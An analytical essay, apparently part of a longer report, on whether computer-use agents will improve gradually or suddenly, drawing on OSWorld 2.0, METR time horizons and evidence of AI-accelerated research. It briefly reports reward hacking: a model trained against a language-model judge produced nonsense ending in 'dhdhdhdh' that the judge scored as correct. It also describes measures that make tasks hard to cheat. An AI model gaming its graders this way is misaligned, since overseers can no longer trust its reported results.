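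## The reasons given for expecting gradual improvement

Recovery training raised a small model's score on web tasks by about ten points, but the model still failed almost every long task it took over after an error. Many people who follow agents expect progress on long tasks to continue through partial gains like this one.

Improvement is gradual if each generation of models completes somewhat more long tasks than the last, so that going from 20% to 90% takes many generations. It is sudden if one generation covers most of that distance. Gradual improvement can still be fast, since a score that rises by three points a month goes from 20% to 90% in about two years. Slow progress can also end in a jump, so a reason to expect a long wait isn't by itself a reason to expect gradual improvement.

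Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is a prominent sceptic about sudden jumps. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he could find no historical precedent for a jump in economic growth. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from 0.2% to 2% a year without any single decisive invention, which means that many small changes can add up to a large one.

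### A jump in ability or a jump in a score

A gradual improvement in an agent's ability can produce a large rise in its completion rate. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints, about the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the agent passes each one independently with probability p. It then completes the task with probability p²⁷. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.97 and then to 0.99, the completion rate rises from about 25% to 44% and then to 76%, while the average partial score rises by only four percentage points.

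The jump in the completion rate still matters to an employer. An agent that gets three claims in four accepted is far more useful than one that gets one in four, even if its skill at each checkpoint has barely changed. But the jump does not show that the model has acquired a new ability.

Real checkpoints aren't independent, though. An agent that misses the refund email may get the lodging amount, the claim's total and the covering note wrong. The table shows how the example changes if checkpoints pass or fail in groups.

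| Chance of passing a checkpoint | 27 independent checkpoints | Nine groups of three | All 27 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 63% | 95% |
| 97% | 44% | 76% | 97% |
| 99% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

The more the checkpoints depend on one another, the less sharply completion rises. Results on *OSWorld 2.0* show strong dependence. If checkpoints were independent, an agent with Claude Opus 5's partial score of 77.7% would complete about one task in 900, but Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks. Completion has also risen roughly in step with the partial score. Between Opus 4.8 in June and Snorkel AI's own run of Opus 5, the partial score rose by 13.5 points and completion by 10.8, assuming the two releases of the benchmark are comparable. The way checkpoints combine is therefore a weak reason to expect a sharp rise in completion.

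### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, accuracy stayed very low across several model sizes and then rose steeply.

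Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness usually came from the scoring. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so accuracy is roughly p⁵, where p is the chance of getting one digit right. When they scored the same kind of answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

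Jason Wei answered that the strict score is often the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Du, Zeng and colleagues raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which compared models by how well they predicted their training text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved, even under smooth scoring.

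A strict score can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but some jumps may be real. A developer can check by plotting partial scores alongside completion rates. If both jump, the scoring rule isn't the explanation. None of these studies tested agents on long computer tasks, and all of them compared models of different sizes or amounts of training rather than tracking the best agents from year to year.

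### Slow and sparse feedback

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that long tasks are slow to learn from. An agent may have to do two hours' worth of computer work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images takes extra computation.

Karpathy complains that the model learns very little at the end of an attempt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a successful attempt makes every action in it more likely, including wrong turns the model happened to recover from. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". If the 493-step expense run were scored as pass or fail, it would yield a single yes or no, the same as a one-click task.

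Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, use a training method that shows exactly when this becomes a problem. The model attempts each task several times, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1. Training then encourages or discourages the behaviour in that attempt according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group of attempts. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. An agent that completes a long task 2% of the time would fail every attempt in a group of eight about 85% of the time.

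Partial rewards let a model learn from a task it has never finished. Suppose four incomplete attempts at an expense claim earn 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the model can learn from the difference between them. Wang and colleagues use partial rewards that a program computes from the final state of the computer.

The program still doesn't identify which step lost the marks. A reward after every step would, but then something has to judge unfinished work, and developers often use a language model. Karpathy says that training against such a judge soon produces nonsense that the judge scores highly. He describes a model whose mathematics scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", but the judge rated them as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but he expects the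 new judge to accept other nonsense.

Waiting time seems a smaller obstacle than Patel suggests, because agents usually work several times faster than people and developers can run many copies at once. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a testing system that carries out more than a million runs an hour on 80,000 virtual machines. However, the runs average under five minutes each, so the system handles short runs. Running more copies provides more feedback but doesn't shorten the wait for any one long task.

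Training can also make runs shorter. The models in *CUA-Gym* learned on their own to send several actions in one tool call, which shortened their runs by 33% to 45% with no loss of performance.

Wang and colleagues show that partial rewards work for computer use, but they measured the gains mainly on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified and did not show that such rewards work on tasks of an hour or more. Sparse feedback therefore remains a fair reason to expect slower progress on the longest tasks, though it gives little indication of whether that progress will be smooth.

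### Scarce recordings of computer work

Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of existing text. Patel points out that no comparable record of computer use exists, and quotes the company Mechanize, which compares the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. Yuan and colleagues ran into the same shortage when they looked for tasks. Companies rarely publish their real workflows, which contain private data and depend on in-house tools, so most public material is beginners' tutorials and isolated problems.

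Some companies have started making their own recordings. In April 2026, TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* described a programme that captures the clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots of Meta's US staff. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", and mentions a January report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload spreadsheets and presentations from past jobs. In June, Fadilpašić's (2026) *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* reported that Meta would pause its programme, with no date for restarting it. The companies' willingness to take such risks suggests that they don't have enough data.

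Screen recordings are a cheaper source of training data. Millions of hours of them are online, but they don't include what the person clicked or typed. Researchers train a model to work out these actions from what changed on the screen. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trains its model on pairs of consecutive screens, with more than 600,000 labelled examples from websites.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps. One model found when each action happened, a second identified details such as the click position or typed text, and GPT-5 wrote a short reason for the action. They trained a small model on these steps and then on human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 9.3% for a copy trained on the demonstrations alone. Some of that gain seems to come from giving the model more computation during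 the test. The experiment shows that videos contain useful lessons, but it doesn't show how much they would add to a strong model, because both scores are far below those of leading agents.

Standard Intelligence makes the much larger claim that computing power, rather than data, now limits computer use. It bases this on work in which it trained one model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors, used that model to label 11 million hours of video, and trained its agent, FDM-1, on part of the result. But the company gives no score on a standard benchmark. On its own tests, the automatic labels worked better than the contractors' labels for pointing and handling interfaces, but worse for typing and verbal memory, which an expense claim requires a lot of.

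Agents can also avoid part of the shortage by using commands and code, which are plentiful in training data. GPT-5.5 does most of its work this way. This is only a partial remedy, since Claude Opus 4.8 completed fewer tasks with only a command line than with screenshots.

The scarcity of data is a reason to expect gradual improvement only if the supply grows slowly. If the missing data arrived all at once, improvement could be sudden.

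### Practice environments built by coding agents

Patel also anticipated the reply that models might be good enough programmers to build their own practice software. He doubted this would happen quickly, because even ideas that look simple take a long time to get right. His example was o1, the first OpenAI model trained at length to reason, which came out about a year and a half after GPT-4. Within a year of his essay, however, several teams had built such software.

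*CUA-Gym* contains 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 94 of which are imitation web applications. Writing one such task by hand takes an expert hours, because the instruction, the starting state and the scoring program all have to fit together. Wang and colleagues give the work to coding agents:

1. One agent reads the task and builds two copies of the computer, one in the starting state and one with the work correctly done.
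2. Another agent writes the scoring program. It sees the task and both computers, but not how its counterpart built them, so it can't simply check for traces of the construction.
3. A coordinating agent sends them back to work until the program reliably tells the two states apart.
4. Language models vote on whether the task is clear and hard to cheat, and a strong agent attempts it to confirm that someone can solve it.

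Two open models trained on about a third of these tasks improved on OSWorld-Verified, the larger from 62.2% to 72.6% and the smaller from 54.5% to 62.1%. Both had first been trained on 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so imitation may account for some of the gain. On WebArena, a set of browser tasks outside the training collection, the larger model gained 2.0 points and the smaller 3.7. Much of the improvement evidently did not carry over to software outside the training tasks.

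Training in a wider variety of environments helps. Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 to 80 environments brought gains that more practice in the same environments did not. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that training in only 10 environments made an agent worse, while 100 helped a great deal and 526 helped further. *EnvSched* (2026), which studies how to choose the most useful practice tasks, describes two smaller collections of environments, EnvFactory and EnvScaler. *MintAct* (2026) and *Fara-1.5* (2026) cover agents that use screens instead of function calls.

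| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Agent works through | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvFactory | 85 | 953 | tool calls | not stated |
| EnvScaler | 191 | about 7,000 | tool calls | programs |
| *Agent World Model* | 1,000 | 10,000 | tool calls | a language-model judge aided by programs |
| Wang and colleagues | 110 | 32,112 | screens | programs |
| *MintAct* (2026) | 3,348 | about 16,300 | screens | a language-model judge |
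| *Fara-1.5* (2026) | 6 | not stated | screens | database changes and a judge |

*Fara-1.5* has only six sites, but they are detailed. They let an agent practise tasks that require a login, or actions it couldn't undo on a real site, such as sending an email. A program compares the site's database before and after the run, and a language model checks that the changes are the ones the task required. *MintAct* relies on a judge for all its rewards, so it is more exposed to the kind of cheating Karpathy describes.

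These collections have weaknesses that matter for long tasks. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) notes that synthetic environments tend to have clear, helpful users and tools that always work correctly. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model to propose tasks for *OSWorld 2.0*, it produced unrealistic files and strings of unrelated operations, and it overlooked valid solutions. Trained people wrote about 90% of the final set. The last stage in *CUA-Gym* may add another bias, because it removes tasks that no current agent can solve.

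Karpathy also warns that a model's outputs look fine one at a time but resemble one another too closely. ChatGPT, he says, has only about three jokes. A thousand generated inboxes could be just as alike. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by basing their environments on surveys of occupations and software use, and their tasks on real documents. Synthetic practice has largely answered the claim that training data is lacking for short computer tasks, but the claim still holds for interdependent work lasting hours.

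### Many weaknesses at once

Karpathy, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said agents can't yet replace an employee because they aren't intelligent enough, can't handle enough kinds of input, can't use computers well and don't remember what people tell them. He thought it would take about a decade to fix these problems.

A simple calculation shows why a list like this suggests that improvement will be gradual. Suppose an agent has four weaknesses, and each independently ruins 30% of its runs. The agent completes 0.7⁴, or 24%, of its tasks. Removing any one weakness raises this only to 34%, removing two to 49%, removing three to 70%, and removing all four to 100%. The gains grow from 10 percentage points for the first fix to 30 for the last, so the last fix will look like a breakthrough regardless of which weakness it removes.

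The weaknesses seem partly separate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score on *OSWorld 2.0*, but GPT-5.5 led by 51.2% to 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision and trailed on the six tasks that call for asking the user a question. Developers also seem to add skills separately. The follow-up essay *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as financial modeling in Excel. The small gains on WebArena after *CUA-Gym* training are also consistent with skills being partly separate.

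But one change can reduce several weaknesses at once. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones could already do a single turn almost perfectly. Nobody had trained the larger models separately in that skill. In a reply to Patel's first essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks agents fail at most useful work because they are bad at acting on their own or generally confused, and that a better model would reduce all such faults. The number of weaknesses is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single clever fix would be enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that a much stronger model could bring a large improvement.

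### The march of nines

Karpathy bases another argument on his years working on self-driving cars. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and a system that works 99% of the time has two. He says each further nine takes the same amount of work. In about 2014, a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, and he thought the problem was nearly solved. In his roughly five years at Tesla, he loosely recalls, his team got through two or three nines, with more still to go.

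Someone can accept Karpathy's premise in full and still expect agents to handle much longer tasks within a few years. Each added nine cuts the error rate to a tenth, so under the compounding formula it makes the feasible task ten times longer, which is 3.3 doublings. Two or three nines in five years means one every 20 to 30 months, so task length would double every six to nine months. METR's original estimate for software tasks was a doubling about every seven months, but the two figures come from different fields and the match is probably luck.

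Patel questioned the comparison with driving, arguing that cars need an exceptional number of nines of reliability because mistakes can kill. He puts the human rate at about one mistake every seven years. Karpathy answered that a bug in serious software can also do enormous harm, such as exposing millions of people's personal data. Office work involves both minor and serious mistakes. A claim with a wrong amount takes minutes to correct after the accounts department sends it back, but an email with the wrong bank statement attached can't be recalled.

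Patel also suggested that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have, so putting an agent to work in a new field might be more like moving a finished self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that models start with so much of what they need. The OSWorld-Pro results give each view some support. MiniMax M3 did far worse on unfamiliar desktops than with rare applications, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better.

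Karpathy offers no measurements to show that each added nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes the same amount of work. Later nines could take more work if the remaining errors are all rare and different, or less if an agent learns to repair nine in ten of its errors, which would add a nine without making any single step more accurate. If the work per nine is constant, this is the premise that most directly implies gradual improvement.

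### Learning on the job

Patel's main argument is that people become useful at work by practising, noticing their failures and picking up small improvements, and that language models don't. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with them for his podcast. A model would start giving good suggestions partway through a session, after he had rewritten its early attempts, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next student.

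A human assistant who files expense claims every month would learn that the accounts department always queries service fees. An agent starts from scratch each time unless its harness saves a note. A note works well for a rule like this, which fits in a sentence, but Patel objects that much of what people learn doesn't. Even in programming, he found that Claude Code would undo a hard-won improvement after summarizing its record, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

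Greenblatt replies that people probably learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is not so different from reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are already shrinking. He also expects developers to make up for inefficient learning by training on many more examples, since what one copy of a model learns can be shared with every other copy. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's own podcast tasks.

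Patel himself expects only part of the change to be gradual. He expects a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they can learn continuously, because they could pool what all their copies learn in different jobs. But he also expects companies to release a flawed early version first, which would give people plenty of warning. One writer of the scenario *AI 2027* replied with a similar prediction, in which developers retrain a model on recent work every week and later every day. In both accounts, continuous learning arrives in stages, though its effects could spread quickly.

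An inability to learn on the job may matter for whole jobs, but it can't explain most of the failures on *OSWorld 2.0*. The information needed for those tasks is available on the computer or from the simulated user, and human testers completed every task without months of experience at the imaginary employer. For example, an agent that overlooked the refund email could have found it by checking the inbox, without remembering last month's claim.

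### The cost of each extra point

More computation raises completion, but each further gain requires more of it. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, completion was roughly 14% at about 37,000 output tokens per task, 18.2% at 150,000, and about 20.5% at 225,000. The first 14 percentage points took a few thousand tokens each, while later points took nearly 30,000 each on average. They conclude that finishing the remaining tasks will take disproportionately more computation.

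Those three points come from three different models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so they don't show what happens when one model can use more tokens. Comparing the models by price also gives a different result from comparing them by tokens. The table divides the cost of an attempt by the completion rate, using the main 500-step runs, in which GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks.

| Agent, several calls per step | Output tokens per task | Completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
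|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37,100 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150,000 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 224,000 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |

Opus 4.7 wrote four times as much as GPT-5.5 and still cost slightly less per completed task. Opus 4.8 completed more tasks with fewer tokens when it could batch its calls. The better evidence for Yuan and colleagues' conclusion is that GPT-5.5's success rate stayed near 14% whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps, so past some point a bigger budget doesn't help a given model complete more tasks.

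A better harness or a newer model can greatly change the cost of a task. With StateAct as its harness, Opus 4.8 cost about $29 per completed task. A person would cost about $80 for the 1.6 hours that a typical task takes, at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. In another harness, the same model cost much more than the person. More recently, OpenAI claimed to have beaten its closest rival on *Agents' Last Exam* at a twentieth of the cost.

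High costs slow adoption and training, but they have fallen too quickly to be a lasting barrier. They are also not a strong reason to expect gradual gains, since a cheaper method can arrive in a single release. Low prices help less than they appear to in the table, because someone has to find the failed attempts, and an agent that fails a task usually fails it again.

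## How fast agents have improved and how long the rest might take

Agents scored 12% on the short tasks of the original OSWorld in 2024 and 90.2% on a revised version in August 2026, overtaking the human testers in roughly two years.

OSWorld 2.0 has a much shorter record, which is hard to interpret because the scores come from different task releases and testers. The closest to a fair comparison is between Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 20.6% in June 2026, and Opus 5, which scored 31.4% in Snorkel AI's test, both with a limit of 500 steps. If that gain took the five months to late November, completion rose by about two percentage points a month, and at that rate it would reach 80% in autumn 2028. Using Anthropic's own score of 55% for Fable 5.2 instead gives a rise of nearly seven points a month, and at that rate completion would reach 80% in March 2027.

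The steeper line is probably wrong, because Anthropic obtained the 55% score on a later version of the benchmark, on which an earlier Claude model had already scored 53%. The shallower line may be too pessimistic, since Opus 5 was no longer the strongest model by November. Five months of scores is too little data to choose between estimates that differ by a year and a half.

### The growth of METR's time horizons

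METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, gives a longer record. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, managed tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The table covers later models. Its last row comes from Lee, and the others come from Time Horizon 1.1, a January revision of the series (METR, 2026).

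| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

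In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so the January figures are slightly out of date. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

The intervals widen because the method needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. The January suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

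METR found that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, which it rounds to seven months. For models since 2023 the doubling time is 131 days, a little over four months, and for models since 2024 it is 89 days. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, but part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. This change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

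*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, suggests that the growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as its exact length. When the reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times are all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon could be 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the people who tried and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

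This is expected, because an error that changes every task's length by the same factor moves the whole line up or down but leaves its slope the same. The slope would change if the error grew with difficulty. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't test.

### Horizons at 80% success

Many readers of METR's chart overlook the success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it can't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these models. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because its 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

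The 80% horizons are certainly much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported from METR's data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon in December 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026 the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about 3.1 hours. (Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts it at 4.)

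The 80% horizon doubled almost three times in the nine months from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, and grew nearly as much in the five months from Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's older tasks. The difference between these growth rates shows that a single pair of models is weak evidence of the trend. An observer could have concluded in December 2025 that 80% horizons had stalled, and five months later that they were growing extremely fast.

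### METR's update of November 2026

METR had to find harder tasks for measuring AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports new measurements of public models' abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially.

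Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. In one task, they had to design a new test of AI systems, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models also seem to be getting better at test design. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So judgement is improving too, but we can't calculate a doubling time from a handful of verbal grades. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

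A likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. In an expense claim, a script can check that the lodging amount is $1,892.49, but it can't easily check whether the agent was right to bother the employee with a question.

Newsroom America also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The update helps with his complaint about narrow benchmarks. It does less to improve the accuracy of the longest horizons, because METR can pay fewer people to finish longer tasks and has to rely more on estimates.

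### How agents do on real work at AI companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published success rates for agents on tasks that the companies' researchers gave them in their work. OpenAI released monthly figures in September and extended them in November, while Google DeepMind gave figures for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam argues that these data contradict METR's chart.

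By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He then estimates the 80% horizon that METR's method would give for each company's current models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five additional points on this index. His estimates are about six hours for Google, 41 times its real-task figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real-task figure.

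A large part of that gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies estimate task lengths for researchers who already know the code, this difference could account for a tenfold gap without any failure by the agents, but a factor of three or four would remain.

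He also says that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's own summary in *Research acceleration* appears to contradict this. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Both can be true. Suppose that the typical task is 2.8 hours long in the first band and 5.7 hours in the second, and draw METR's kind of S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month. The curves give these horizons:

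| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that agents could complete with 50% success grew nearly as fast as METR's horizons, but the length at 80% success hardly grew. The 80% figures are uncertain because each curve has only two points and extends far below the bands that OpenAI reported, though their direction matches Naam's analysis of the fuller data.

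A likely cause is that agents still fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These uneven success rates keep the 80% horizon short even while agents improve quickly at the work they handle well.

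Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some progress. Employees may count a task as done and later find mistakes in it, which would exaggerate progress. OpenAI calls its picture partial, and nobody outside the company can check it. The finding still matters more to employers than METR's chart does, because they care how often an agent succeeds at whatever work comes up.

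### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The main reason to expect a faster pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to data on training and computing power and to results for unreleased models, and they conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

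They estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the report as quoted by Mowshowitz.

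METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own models in research causes about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without that help would have risen by only about a fifth. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

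Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers rather than working alone. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company.

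The public can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate badly needs more and better evidence. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

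The published part has weaknesses too. The measured acceleration depends partly on three unreleased models. An earlier estimate of the acceleration, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 and made without the newest of those models, was 1.7. The index covers work that is easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding may be consistent with METR's, which ruled out only training compute and not other inputs such as compute for experiments. But it makes 80% look high.

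METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it says it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The study is decent evidence that one leading company has sped up, but rather weak evidence about how much more it will speed up.

METR's finding of twofold progress also doesn't measure computer use. Faster research at Anthropic would bring stronger models sooner, and stronger models have finished more of OSWorld 2.0. But the finding covers work with a clear specification and a checkable answer, where agents were already strongest.

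### Forecasts and the events so far

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts after METR's study. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that all of its forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, previously had a median date of about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would include every task described so far.

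These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development and that the acceleration METR estimated will continue. The group names METR's estimate as its largest single source of evidence. Much of its discussion is about research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas, which it sees as the main thing companies still need people for. If models gain this ability, the rest may follow quickly. METR's test-design task is one of the few direct measurements of something similar, and the best models have only just reached the required standard on it. Mowshowitz shares much of the group's concern but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

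The original scenario has a mixed record. In August 2025 a commenter in the thread by tdo pointed out that its fast curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview reached three or four hours about five months later than the curve. Naam says that in the scenario, agents can by now complete software tasks that take people months. A month of work is about 170 hours, and his index-based estimate for OpenAI's current models is nine hours.

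AI Futures calculates that if METR's figures are right, AI-driven acceleration of research is five months ahead of the same scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given acceleration like this about a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasters therefore overestimated the length of tasks that agents would complete and underestimated how much agents would help researchers. An agent that can't finish a month-long project alone can still be useful to someone who can check its work every hour.

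In his 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel made a prediction about a task much more like the expense claim. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. The job includes finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He compared AI computer use in 2025 to GPT-2, and the ability to do this job to GPT-4, which came out four years after GPT-2. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 that would fall short of a week-long project.

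Events so far fit his account. The best agents now finish at most just over half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. That is far more than they could do when he wrote, but still far short of a week's work.

### From three hours to a working week

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of when agents might reach a 40-hour week. If a horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach 40 hours is

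d × log₂(40 / h)

The horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. Reaching 40 hours would take about a 12.9-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2023, that would take 15 months, until August 2027. At one every seven months, the pace over the whole series, it would take 26 months, until July 2028. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, all at 80% success.

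| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, May 2026 | 3.1 hours | 3.7 | 15 months | 26 months |
| The same, as Naam gives it | 4 hours | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| Index-based estimate for OpenAI's current models | 9 hours | 2.2 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 7.2 | 29 months | 51 months |
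| Real tasks at Google | 9 minutes | 8.1 | 32 months | 56 months |

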